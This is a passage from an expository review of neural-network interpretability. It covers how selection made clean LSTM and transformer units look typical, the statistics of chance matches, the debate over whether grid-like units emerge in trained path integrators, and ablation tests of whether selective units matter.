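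The hundredfold gap between 35% and 0.3% may largely reflect how the neurons were judged rather than differences between the models. Coming up with a plausible hypothesis about a neuron's strongest responses is far easier than describing the neuron well enough to predict its activity. A neuron can also get a low automated score because it was described poorly, even if someone else would have described it well. Other work on language models starts from a feature and searches for single neurons that respond to it. Feucht and Bau describe one such search, which used probes restricted to a single neuron and found, among others, a neuron that detects Python code. This search shows that such neurons exist, but not what share of all neurons they make up.

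None of these rates can be used to estimate the rate in LSTMs, even with the same criterion. The neurons in the transformer studies are in feed-forward layers, which compute new values at each position, whereas an LSTM cell carries its value forward. Many transformer neurons are also close to zero most of the time, so their strongest responses are a fair summary of when they are active, but an LSTM cell can carry information at both ends of its range and in between. The models also differ in size and input. A character-level LSTM with a few hundred cells has to track brackets, line breaks and spelling, whereas a transformer that takes whole words or pieces of words as input has much less spelling to track.

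Nobody seems to have published a blind rating of randomly sampled LSTM units, or a comparable count for newer recurrent designs such as xLSTMs and state-space models. For LSTMs trained on text, the available estimates are Karpathy's impression of 5% and Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's 16%. Both suggest that only a minority of units look clean, but neither shows how many of those would remain clean over their whole range.

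## How selection made clean units look typical

*Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a Stanford course, shows six pictures of LSTM cells from the 2015 paper. The first has no label, and the other five are labelled with what each cell tracks. If 5% of cells are interpretable, as Karpathy guessed, six cells drawn at random would include 0.3 interpretable ones on average. The lecturers disclose the search in the slides' heading, "Searching for interpretable cells", but a student who remembers the pictures and forgets the heading will have a very wrong idea of the typical cell.

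The impression that clean units are typical depends on which units researchers choose to examine, which features they compare those units with, which passages they print and which findings they repeat.

### Choosing the unit and the feature

Karpathy was open about choosing units that looked interesting. The caption in the academic paper likewise calls its pictures only "several examples".

Choosing units because they are interesting also misrepresents the clean ones. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that most of the GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 described well "are not very interesting". If LSTMs are similar, showing only quotation and indentation cells leaves out most of the clean cells as well as the unclear ones.

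Large models have too many units for anyone to look at each one, so researchers make a shortlist first. Sajjad and colleagues mention unusually high or low variance as one criterion. Ranking by high variance favours cells that behave like switches. If a fifth of the text is inside quotations, a perfect quotation cell that jumps between −1 and +1 has a variance of 0.64, while a cell whose values are spread evenly over the same range has a variance of 0.33. A shortlist ranked this way will contain a larger share of clean, switch-like cells than the network does.

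Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, started from a feature, sentiment. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, then trained a probe to predict from those units whether a review was positive or negative. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the researchers noticed that the probe used surprisingly few units, looked more closely and found one that predicted sentiment very well by itself.

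The probe had an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its weights and so pushes most weights to exactly zero. The more common L2 penalty uses the sum of their squares. The choice affects how concentrated a feature looks. Suppose unit U carries sentiment and unit V carries the same signal 10% more strongly. To recover the signal with the smallest penalty, an L1 probe puts a weight of 0.91 on V and nothing on U, whereas an L2 probe puts 0.45 on U and 0.50 on V. Someone reading only the weights would see one sentiment unit in the first case and two in the second, although the network is the same. Sajjad and colleagues note that the researchers who studied grammatical number used L2, which favours groups of units, and that others have combined the two penalties.

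Radford and colleagues wanted to do well at sentiment analysis and picked a training text that resembled that task, so sentiment was not a randomly chosen feature either. In other tests, the network had no noticeable advantage over similar methods at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and it did poorly at judging how closely two image captions were related in meaning. They describe no single unit for either task. They nevertheless write in their abstract that such networks learn "disentangled features corresponding to high-level concepts", and the only example they give there is the sentiment unit.

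### How much chance can explain

Someone who searches thousands of units will find a decent match for almost any label if the test set is small. Suppose that 4,096 independent units have nothing to do with sentiment, and that someone calculates each unit's correlation with the labels of n reviews. Each correlation will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of the 4,096, ignoring sign, will be about 3.8 standard deviations from zero on average:

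$$E\left[\max_i |r_i|\right] \approx \frac{3.8}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 reviews, the largest chance correlation is about 0.38, compared with about 0.08 for a typical unit in the same network. An ordinary significance test, which doesn't correct for the number of units tested, would give the unit with the largest correlation a p-value of about 0.0001. With 25,000 reviews, the size of the usual IMDB test set, the largest chance correlation falls to about 0.02.

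A threshold on the sentiment neuron classifies about 92% of IMDB test reviews correctly. If half the reviews are positive and the errors are balanced, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. Chance couldn't explain a correlation this high even with only 100 reviews.

Testing many features as well as many units raises the strongest chance correlation surprisingly little. A hundred unrelated labels and 4,096 units give 409,600 pairs, but the strongest correlation among them would be only about 4.8 standard deviations from zero, which is just under 0.5 with 100 reviews and about 0.03 with 25,000.

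These figures assume that the units are independent, but units in the same network aren't, because they process the same text and feed into one another. If the 4,096 units were correlated enough to be equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the multiplier would drop from 3.8 to about 2.8.

Dependence in the data has the opposite effect, and for text it can matter far more. A passage of 2,000 characters with five quotations is closer to ten observations than to 2,000, because a slowly changing cell may keep one value throughout each of the five quoted and five unquoted stretches. If such a cell were high or low at random in each stretch, it would have a 1 in 512 chance of matching the quotations perfectly or being their exact opposite. Among 1,300 such cells, roughly the number in Karpathy's two LSTMs, two or three would do so. The quotation cell in the 2015 paper is still unlikely to be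 a fluke, because its colour changes at the quotation marks, and a cell that drifted at random would change exactly there only by coincidence.

So the selection of units doesn't cast much doubt on the existence of either famous example, but it makes them useless as evidence about other units. The best of 4,096 units could have a correlation of 0.85 whether all or none of the other 4,095 were clean.

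### Choosing the passages

To illustrate how the sentiment neuron behaves, Radford and colleagues coloured six reviews character by character. They drew the six at random from a set of 100 "high contrast" reviews, presumably ones in which the unit's value was strongly positive or negative. The random draw prevented them from picking the six best-looking examples, but it couldn't make the six typical, since reviews that left the unit near zero had no chance of appearing. If the 100 came from a test set of 25,000, they were 0.4% of it.

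The same paper also includes a histogram of the unit's final value across IMDB reviews in general, with two clear humps for negative and positive reviews and some overlap between them. The histogram is a better guide to how the unit usually behaves than the coloured reviews, which are best treated as illustrations.

Many later studies show only the inputs that activate a unit most. Feucht and Bau call this one of the most common ways to understand a neuron and trace it to 2009 work by Dumitru Erhan. Cell A from the earlier example of a distributed code shows how this method can mislead. The cell holds (q + e)/2, where q is +1 inside a quotation and e is +1 near the end of a line, so it reaches its maximum only when both are +1. All of its top examples will therefore be inside quotations, and someone who reads ten of them may well call it a quotation cell, although its value is zero near the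 start of a line inside a quotation. In a text without quotations, q is always −1, so the top examples will all be near the ends of lines, and a reader would call the same cell a line-length cell.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found something like this in a real network. BERT is a transformer that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each number in the final layer as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through it, taken from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences and a collection of online novels.

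For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets began with dates and described historical events. The top sentences from the novels described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or briefcase. Any one of these lists, seen alone, would have been enough to give the neuron a convincing name.

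To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 25 neurons at random and had two annotators look for a pattern in sets of ten top sentences. They mixed in sets of ten random sentences, and the annotators didn't know which sets were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. The annotators were therefore mostly seeing real patterns, but the patterns changed with the source of the text. Each neuron had 2.5 different ones on average across the four sources. (Random combinations of neurons produced patterns just as often as single neurons did, which matters for the later case against studying single units.)

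Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to differences between the four text sources. Sentences from each source occupy a different region of BERT's representation space, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's source with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a neuron's axis in one source therefore needn't resemble those in another.

They also point out that BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore often neighbours that tend to share a topic, whether or not the neuron is related to that topic. Outliers add to this effect. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric made the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10%, so outliers don't fully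 explain it.

The annotators contributed as well. One found patterns at a rate of 0.56 per set of sentences, another at a rate of 1.6.

Some of BERT's neurons do track something across very different texts, although ten top sentences from one source aren't enough to identify them. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's range of activation into five bands and checked whether the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.6% of pairs showed a trend in the same direction in all four sources, which would almost never happen by chance.

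Bolukbasi's annotators agreed on a pattern in 14% of sets that contained only random sentences. That rate doesn't carry over to LSTMs, because BERT's neurons summarise whole sentences, whereas an LSTM cell changes with every character. But Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's figure of 16% comes from the same method of reading top examples, with five contexts per unit, all from a single source. The tasks differ too much to subtract 14% from 16%, but the 16% is hard to interpret without a similar control using random examples.

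Karpathy's coloured passages are better than top examples for checking whether a cell responds to more than one thing, because they show continuous text, including the parts where the cell is off. A reader could see a quotation cell also switch on in parentheses, but only if the passage contained some, and a single passage from *War and Peace* may not.

### How the claims travelled

People who retold Karpathy's work were uneven about keeping his caveats, such as his remark that many of his conclusions were "slightly hand-wavy".

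*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) says that Karpathy and colleagues "discovered several interpretable cells" in their 2015 paper. "Several" is accurate but doesn't indicate how many cells weren't interpretable. The summary also describes one kind of cell as representing the length of the sentence. The cell in the 2015 paper tracked the length of the *line*, which in a printed novel has little to do with where sentences end. This description makes the cell sound more impressive linguistically than one that predicts line breaks.

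Sajjad and colleagues were more careful, citing the 2015 paper as their main example of visualisation but listing among the method's limits that "not all neurons are visually interpretable". Courses helped spread the pictures. A Georgia Tech course, for example, reuses the Stanford slides, with credit, under the same heading. The pictures are easy to copy into a lecture without Karpathy's caveats, which were in the surrounding text.

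The researchers who found the sentiment neuron generalized from it themselves. In OpenAI's announcement, they wrote that they believed the phenomenon was "a general property of certain large neural networks" trained to predict the next step in their input. They had found one such neuron, in one network. The word "certain" also makes the belief almost impossible to refute, because any network without a clean unit can be counted as one the claim doesn't cover. They did report that the results were weaker on long documents, that the model struggled with text unlike reviews, and that the underlying phenomena were "more mysterious than clear".

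*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), a critique of the field, mistakenly credits Radford and colleagues with finding neurons for cat faces and human bodies, although their network processed only text.

### What one example can prove

Karpathy and colleagues can fairly reply that they set out to show that interpretable cells exist, which calls for searching every cell in the best network and printing the clearest case. A random sample would be a worse method. If 5% of cells are clean, a random sample of ten would contain none 60% of the time. The criticism applies to people who treat the clearest case as typical.

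Leavitt and Morcos think existence proofs are usually weak evidence, except where there was strong reason to doubt that the thing existed. The 2015 paper arguably qualifies for this exception, because there were doubts about whether training would produce a quotation cell. By 2017, cells that tracked brackets and quotes were less surprising, but sentiment is a far more abstract property than an open bracket, and Radford and colleagues write that they were surprised to find a unit that tracked it.

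Leavitt and Morcos argue that pictures of single units encourage people to assume that the picture shows how the unit behaves, that the unit is responsible for a definite part of what the network does, and that the unit is typical of the network. They advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels, because a vivid picture can produce a strong feeling of understanding whether or not these assumptions are true. They also warn that inspecting examples by eye makes it easy to cherry-pick without meaning to.

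Several easy checks would limit these errors. Researchers who show five chosen cells can show five random ones beside them. They can take passages from the whole range of a unit's activity, including places where the activity doesn't match the supposed feature. They can choose a unit on one part of the data and report its score on another, so that luck in the search doesn't inflate the score. Bolukbasi and colleagues also recommend testing each interpretation on several datasets, because held-out text from the same source would still have suggested that neuron 221 was about songs.

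A matched control can replace the calculation that assumes independent units. The researcher breaks the link between the labels and the text, repeats the entire search and records the best score, then does this many times. The units themselves don't change, so the resulting scores account for their correlations. Shuffling the labels is enough for reviews. For quotations, shuffling the labels character by character would destroy the long stretches that make chance matches likely, so it is better to slide the whole sequence of labels along the text by a random distance.

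These checks can show that a unit tracks a feature and how unusual the unit is, but not that the network uses it. Leavitt and Morcos illustrate the difference by refining a hypothesis in steps. They start with the claim that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function, which is too vague for any result to contradict. The next version predicts that selective neurons will exist if selectivity is important. This can be proven wrong, but it doesn't specify how many selective neurons to expect by chance, and they might exist without being important. A better version predicts that removing a selective neuron will reduce accuracy, which an ablation can test.

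In the strongest ablation tests, researchers predict where the damage will occur and how large it will be, and compare this with what a rival explanation predicts. For the quotation cell, they would predict that removing it harms the network's predictions that depend on the text being inside a quotation, and that removing cells that track quotations less closely does less harm. If the network relies on a distributed code instead, removing the combination of cells that best tracks quotations should do more damage than removing any single cell.

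## Grid-like units and selection among trained networks

Removing the quotation cell from Karpathy's LSTM would test whether that network relies on it, but wouldn't show how many other networks develop such a cell. Karpathy and colleagues took their cells from the best LSTM for each text, and Radford and colleagues described one unit in one network. If a team trains many networks and publishes the one with the most striking units, readers will overestimate how often training produces them, even if the team shows every unit in that network. The only large count of how many trained networks develop a particular kind of unit seems to come from neuroscience, where researchers train recurrent networks to model how animals navigate.

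### Path integration and grid cells

An animal in the dark can keep track of its position by adding up its own movements. If it walks three metres east and four metres north, it is five metres from where it started. This is path integration, and in symbols it is just a running sum of velocities v over time steps of length Δt:

$$x_t = x_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{t} v_s \Delta t$$

Errors in the velocities add up too, so the estimate gets worse on long journeys. The task suits a recurrent network, which receives a velocity at each step and has to carry the position in its state.

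Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian entorhinal cortex that many neuroscientists link to path integration. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many places on the floor. These places form a lattice of equilateral triangles, so each has six neighbours arranged in a hexagon. Place cells, in the nearby hippocampus, fire at one or a few places without a regular pattern.

To look for grid-like units in a network, researchers send a simulated animal around an arena and average each unit's activity at each location. They then rotate a copy of the map's pattern of repetition and measure how well it correlates with the original. A hexagonal lattice matches after 60° but not after 90°, and a square lattice does the opposite. The grid score is the correlation at 60° minus the correlation at 90°.

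### The claims that grids emerge

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units to output an animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. Some units were active at regularly spaced places, others along a wall or in parallel bands, and most of the rest had stable but irregular activity maps. The paper shows the maps of all 100 units, including those that aren't grid-like, but Cueva and Wei sorted them by eye and don't report what share were grid-like. In square arenas the units' lattices tended to be rectangular, whereas real grid cells often have triangular lattices even in square arenas.

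The grid-like units appeared only when the networks were trained with noise in their units and a "metabolic cost", a penalty on squared activity. Cueva and Wei stated this openly and called such constraints crucial.

In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues published a larger model in *Nature*, which had grid-like units in a layer after an LSTM. They wrote that such representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Caswell Barry, one of the researchers, described the aim differently to Quanta Magazine (2018), as finding "an appropriate task so that it would actually develop grid cells".

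In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) offered a mathematical account of why the lattices form. They claim in the highlights of their later paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, that "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells".

### More than 11,000 networks

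To estimate how often grid-like units emerge, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained over 11,000 networks on path integration in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They varied the architecture (including LSTMs), the activation function, the optimizer, the random seed and how the network had to report its position. A network passed the task if its average error was below 10 cm, and it counted as possibly grid-like if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

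Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, and about 10% of those had grid-like activity, according to MIT News (2022). That is roughly 1,000 networks.

The one-unit criterion is easy to meet. If each of 1,024 units had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by accident, 64% of networks would qualify. Schaeffer and colleagues note that some units trained on one kind of target scored highly because their maps were triangular, even though nothing in the maps repeated. So probably fewer than 10% of these networks had real lattices.

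Even an exact share would not be a natural constant, because it depends on the mix of settings in the sweep. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, which should have raised the rate. The form of the output, or readout target, made the most difference:

| Readout target | What the network must output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | x and y coordinates | no lattices |
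| Polar | distance and angle from a home point | no lattices |
| Gaussian | activity of many artificial place cells, each a smooth bump around its own location | no lattices |
| Difference of Gaussians | the same, with a wider bump subtracted from each | lattices at most rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes | a similar bump with a surrounding dip, normalised across all the place cells | lattices at suitable widths |

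Sorscher's theory helps to explain the table. Under its simplifying assumptions, a unit learns the spatial pattern that is strongest in the targets. A Gaussian bump of width σ contains each spatial frequency k in proportion to exp(−σ²k²/2). This is largest at k = 0, which means a pattern that is constant across the floor. Subtracting a bump that is twice as wide but has the same volume gives

$$e^{-\sigma^2 k^2/2} - e^{-2\sigma^2 k^2}$$

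which is zero at k = 0 and largest at k ≈ 0.96/σ. Waves of that frequency are equally strong in every direction. If activity can't be negative, the theory favours three waves at 60° to one another, and their sum is a hexagonal lattice. With σ = 12 cm, the points of the lattice would be about 91 cm apart. The researcher's choice of bump therefore largely fixes the spacing before training starts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the spacing did increase with the width of the bump, and that almost every network learned only one spacing, whereas animals have several.

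The subtraction has to be nearly exact. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the earlier papers described two bumps of equal height, although the code used softmaxes. In two dimensions, a bump of the same height and twice the width has four times the volume, so the constant pattern dominates again. Networks trained on the equal-height version didn't develop grids. In a dense sweep of the settings the theory allows, one of 1,086 runs had higher grid scores than the softmax networks. Two other runs with the same settings but different random seeds had low scores.

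The grid-like units also disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues made the artificial place cells more realistic by giving them several firing places each and a range of widths. The networks still tracked position accurately.

If 10% of networks had a grid-like unit, a team that tried 20 independent networks would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that did. The sweep doesn't show whether the earlier teams worked this way or how many networks they discarded. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that knowledge of grid cells guided the design, because the choices that produce lattices don't improve path integration.

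### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and are absent when it predicts they should be. On this view, failures under other conditions don't show that the result is fragile. A theory that specifies which targets produce lattices is more useful than a report that lattices appeared.

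Even under this defence, the outcome depends on the targets, which is the main point of the rejoinder, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023). The rejoinder's best evidence comes from Sorscher's own 2019 paper, in which networks without any velocity input developed grids when trained to reproduce the same targets, so they couldn't have been integrating a path. The rejoinder also disputes that the theory's predictions are reliable, because most networks trained on differences of Gaussians inside the permitted region failed to form grids.

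The two groups also disagree about how precisely the width of the bump must be set. Schaeffer wrote in an online summary of the 2022 paper that changing it from 12 cm to 11 or 13 cm eliminates the grids. Sorscher and colleagues reported grids throughout that range, in networks with 4,096 units instead of 1,024. Schaeffer and colleagues then repeated their wider sweep, from 8 to 20 cm, with 4,096 units and again found that grids depended strongly on the width. This supports their general claim that grids are sensitive to the width, but the claim that a one-centimetre change eliminates them looks too strong.

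Researchers also disagreed about Gaussian targets. Sorscher and colleagues released code in which an LSTM trained on these targets produced square lattices. The LSTM was followed by a layer with 50% dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the lattices disappeared when they reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the optimizer, although the network still tracked position well.

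Other groups have since found different additions that produce grids. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) describes a constraint that makes steps of equal length across the floor change the network's state by equal amounts, whatever the direction of the step. This constraint was crucial for hexagonal patterns in several types of recurrent network. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* presents a network that performs path integration without grid cells. Path integration alone is therefore not enough to produce grid-like units, although Sorscher's theory remains a good guide to which targets might produce them.

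### Removing the grid-like units

Path integration may depend on other units even in a network that develops grid-like ones. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, tested this with Sorscher's architecture and softmax targets, which favour grids. Their network had 4,096 recurrent units and learned three environments that differed only in where the artificial place cells fired. Its grid-like units had a spacing of about 84 cm, close to the 91 cm that the calculation above gives for the same widths.

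Schøyen and colleagues grouped the units by the symmetry of their maps. Three groups, with 604 units in total, had maps of parallel bands, and the direction of the bands differed by about 60° between groups. Together, the activity of these units formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A torus is expected from a code for position that repeats in two directions, because moving far enough in either direction returns the activity to its starting point. The researchers called these units toroidal and compared them with the 604 units that had the highest grid scores. Only 56 units belonged to both sets, fewer than the 89 or so expected by chance.

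They then switched off growing numbers of units from each set by setting their incoming weights to zero, and measured the error in position after 20 steps. Removing units with high grid scores did about as much damage as removing random units, while removing toroidal units did much more. By the time 200 toroidal units were gone, the torus had broken down and the network had almost completely lost its ability to integrate paths. The torus survived the removal of 200 random units, of which about 30 would have been toroidal.

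So the units that look most like grid cells weren't the ones this network mainly used to update its position. A hexagonal lattice is the sum of three sets of bands, so a unit could acquire a hexagonal map by combining signals that the band-like units carry. Schøyen and colleagues suggest that the grid-like units help turn the network's state into place-cell outputs. After these units were removed, the error hardly grew over the course of a path, whereas it would have grown if the network needed them to add up movements.

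The comparison has weaknesses. The grid-like set was the top 604 grid scorers, to match the size of the toroidal set, with no threshold applied, so the lower-ranked units may not have had clear lattices. The sets were also not matched for average activity or connection strength, and removing toroidal units might do more damage simply because they are more active. The random set is a weak control because 954 of the network's units were silent, and removing a silent unit has no effect. Nearly a quarter of the random set was silent, which makes it more surprising that removing the grid-like units did no more damage than removing the random set.

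Some evidence suggests that grid-like units matter for a different task. Nautilus reports that in Banino's maze experiments, only the networks with grid cells took a shortcut when a barrier was removed. But this compares separate networks, which could differ in other ways, and taking a shortcut requires more than keeping track of position.

### What carries over to language LSTMs

The navigation studies show that a unit can be typical of one training setup but rare across setups that solve the task equally well. The same could be true in language models. Karpathy's quotation cell might appear in nearly every LSTM trained on *War and Peace*, or only at certain sizes, dropout rates or random seeds. The best parenthesis units in Bau and colleagues' translation models varied widely in quality from model to model, so the choice of model can considerably affect how good a unit researchers find.

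Schaeffer and colleagues argue that networks trained on the same task are more likely to share what they represent than how single units represent it. A network can spread the same few quantities over its units in many ways, and training needn't favour one that gives a unit a simple map. By the same argument, most good character-level models of a novel may track quotations, while far fewer do so with a single unit.

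The 10% figure describes one sweep, one task and one criterion, so it doesn't transfer to text. The criticism that researchers built the result into the training target also applies much less to language models. Karpathy's networks had to predict the next character, and nobody designed that target to produce a cell that stays on inside quotation marks. The novel already contained quotations, and tracking them helps predict the next character, whereas the targets that produced lattices didn't make the navigation networks more accurate.

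A similar count for text would take little compute by today's standards. Someone could train the same LSTM from 20 random seeds, score the best quotation cell in each on held-out text, then repeat this with different sizes and dropout rates. If all 20 networks had a clean quotation cell, we could be 95% confident that at least 86% of networks trained by that recipe would have one. A single network with such a cell would give a lower limit of only 5%, even if it hadn't been selected for having one.

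## Whether clean units matter more than other units

Even if all 20 of those networks had a clean quotation cell, their predictions might not depend on it. To find out, researchers ablate the unit by clamping its activity at a constant and measure how much worse the network does. The causal importance of a unit u is the change

$$I(u) = L_{u\ \text{clamped}} - L$$

where L is the network's loss, the average of −log p over the test data, and p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Some studies use the fall in accuracy instead.

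### Redundant and necessary units

Suppose a network estimates the probability that text is quoted from two units, J and K, which are both +1 inside quotations and −1 outside. It adds their values, doubles the sum and applies the logistic function. Half of the test text is quoted.

| Units clamped at zero | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.02 |
| J only | 100% | 0.13 |
| K only | 100% | 0.13 |
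| J and K | 50% | 0.69 |

The two units are redundant. The network can do the task with either one alone, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Someone who removed them one at a time and looked only at accuracy would conclude that neither matters. The loss does rise a little when one unit is missing, because the network then gives the right answer a probability of 88% instead of 98%.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, describe the opposite case. Two units are each on or off at random, and the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of them is on. Either unit alone carries no information about the answer, so its selectivity index is 0 and a probe trained on it would do no better than chance. But clamping either unit reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

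So a network can depend on a completely unselective unit and not need a perfectly selective one. Probe accuracy doesn't show which units matter either, since a probe trained on J alone would be right every time even though the network doesn't need J. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) also points out that information a linear probe can no longer read may still affect a network's decision. The network may encode the information nonlinearly or in other units, or later computations may already have used it. The last is always possible in a recurrent network, because each step passes its results to the next.

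Changing a unit's value can steer a network even when removing the unit would change no answers. J is such a unit. If K is +1, forcing J to −3 flips the network's answer. Bau and colleagues steered their LSTM translation models in this way. In an English–Spanish model, they took the unit that best predicted the tense of the translated verb and changed its value before the translation was produced. Past-tense verbs came out in the present 67% of the time, and present-tense verbs came out in the past 49% of the time. When changing present to past failed, the word usually ended up with no tense. Grammatical number and gender were harder to change. Even when they altered five units at once, they succeeded at most 37% of the time for number and 21% for gender.

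Some of these changes were extreme. In their printed examples, Bau and colleagues set a tense unit to −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, although an LSTM's hidden state always stays between −1 and 1. Such an experiment shows that the rest of the network responds to the unit in the expected direction, but not how much the network depends on the unit at ordinary values.

### Choices that change the answer

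The effect of clamping a unit to a constant depends on which constant is used. In many image networks, units are zero when nothing excites them, so zero is a natural way to represent absence. A perfect quotation cell is +1 inside quotations and −1 outside them, so the rest of the network never receives a zero from it. If a fifth of the text is quoted, the cell's mean is −0.6, which is close to its value outside quotations. Clamping it at the mean would therefore mostly harm predictions inside quotations, while clamping it at zero could harm predictions everywhere.

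Experiments haven't settled whether it is better to clamp units at their mean or at zero. Morcos and colleagues found that clamping at the mean did more damage, whereas Amjad and colleagues found a few cases in which it did slightly less damage than clamping at zero. Reporting results for both would show whether a conclusion depends on the choice.

In a recurrent network, the effect of erasing a unit also depends on when it is erased. Bau and colleagues let the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, run to the end. Then, before the decoder produced the translation, they set the chosen units to zero at every word. By then, other units could already have used the information in the erased ones. This procedure measures what the decoder takes directly from a unit, so it can miss the importance of a unit that mainly helps the encoder compute something else.

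Because units can be redundant, many researchers rank them, remove more and more from one end of the ranking and plot the network's performance. Amjad and colleagues did this for a layer of 500 units in a network that classifies small photographs. They found that about 100 of the most informative units were enough for full accuracy, but they had to remove about 250 units to make the network fail completely. Either 100 or 250 could be defended as the number of units the network uses, depending on whether one means sufficiency or necessity.

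An average over all the test data can hide a large effect on a few characters. Suppose closing quotation marks make up 0.5% of characters and removing a cell raises the loss on them by 2. The average loss would rise by only 0.01. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), removing a concept from a network is successful if it damages the behaviour associated with that concept and leaves other behaviours intact. A test of the quotation cell would therefore measure the loss on closing marks separately from the loss on all other characters.

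Clamping a unit that mixes features can't pass this test. In the earlier example of a distributed code, cell A holds half of a quotation signal and half of a line-position signal, so clamping it removes both halves. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) proposes a gentler intervention for such units. It strongly suppresses values that clearly belong to the unwanted concept and only slightly weakens values that several concepts share.

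Finally, removing any 50 units will usually do some harm. The fairest comparison for removing clean units is removing random sets of the same size from the same layer, ideally with similar activity and connection strengths.

### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues tested whether removing selective units does more damage than removing unselective ones. They clamped each unit at zero and used Spearman's correlation to compare the rise in loss with the unit's selectivity index. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. In a network that recognised MNIST handwritten digits, it was 0.095, and many highly selective units had little effect on the loss when removed. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to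 matter less. In a larger ImageNet network, they also found no sign that selective units mattered more. They concluded that studying highly selective units "may be misleading" as a way of understanding networks.

None of these networks was recurrent. Morcos and colleagues also measured selectivity for classes, the possible answers, and warned that their results might not apply to selectivity for features of the input. In a character-level language model, the classes are the possible next characters. A quotation cell is selective for a feature of the text so far, so the study doesn't directly address it.

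Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed units from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they removed a unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on photographs of waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

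The worst-hit of 365 classes will probably lose some accuracy by chance. The test set had 200 photographs per class. If removing a unit changed the result for a random 5% of them, with gains and losses equally likely, the worst-hit class would typically lose nearly 5 percentage points. Removing the bed or waterfall unit caused far larger losses. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the test with random directions, which combine many units, and the worst-hit classes lost less than when single units were removed. Chance should have affected both tests in much the same way, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

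As Morcos and colleagues had found, a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much removing it would reduce overall accuracy, but it did predict the damage to the worst-hit class well. Zhou and colleagues also used a unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class would lose the most accuracy. They trained the predictor on three networks and tested it on two others, where it was right about 38% of the time. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but it also means that the name someone would give a unit often doesn't identify the class most affected by its removal.

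They also removed groups of units, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing ten units this way lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing ten random units had a negligible effect. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers selected the units for the damage their removal caused. Removing units chosen only for their selectivity would have tested the disputed claim more directly.

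Amjad and colleagues offered another explanation for the negative correlation. In their networks, units in later layers were more selective than those in earlier layers, but also more redundant. Suppose removing a first-layer unit lowers performance by 5 points if its selectivity is 0.1 and by 7 points if its selectivity is 0.3, while removing a second-layer unit lowers performance by 1 point if its selectivity is 0.6 and by 3 points if its selectivity is 0.8. More selective units matter more within each layer but seem to matter less across the whole network, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. When Amjad and colleagues ranked units separately within each layer, removing the more selective or informative ones generally did more damage.

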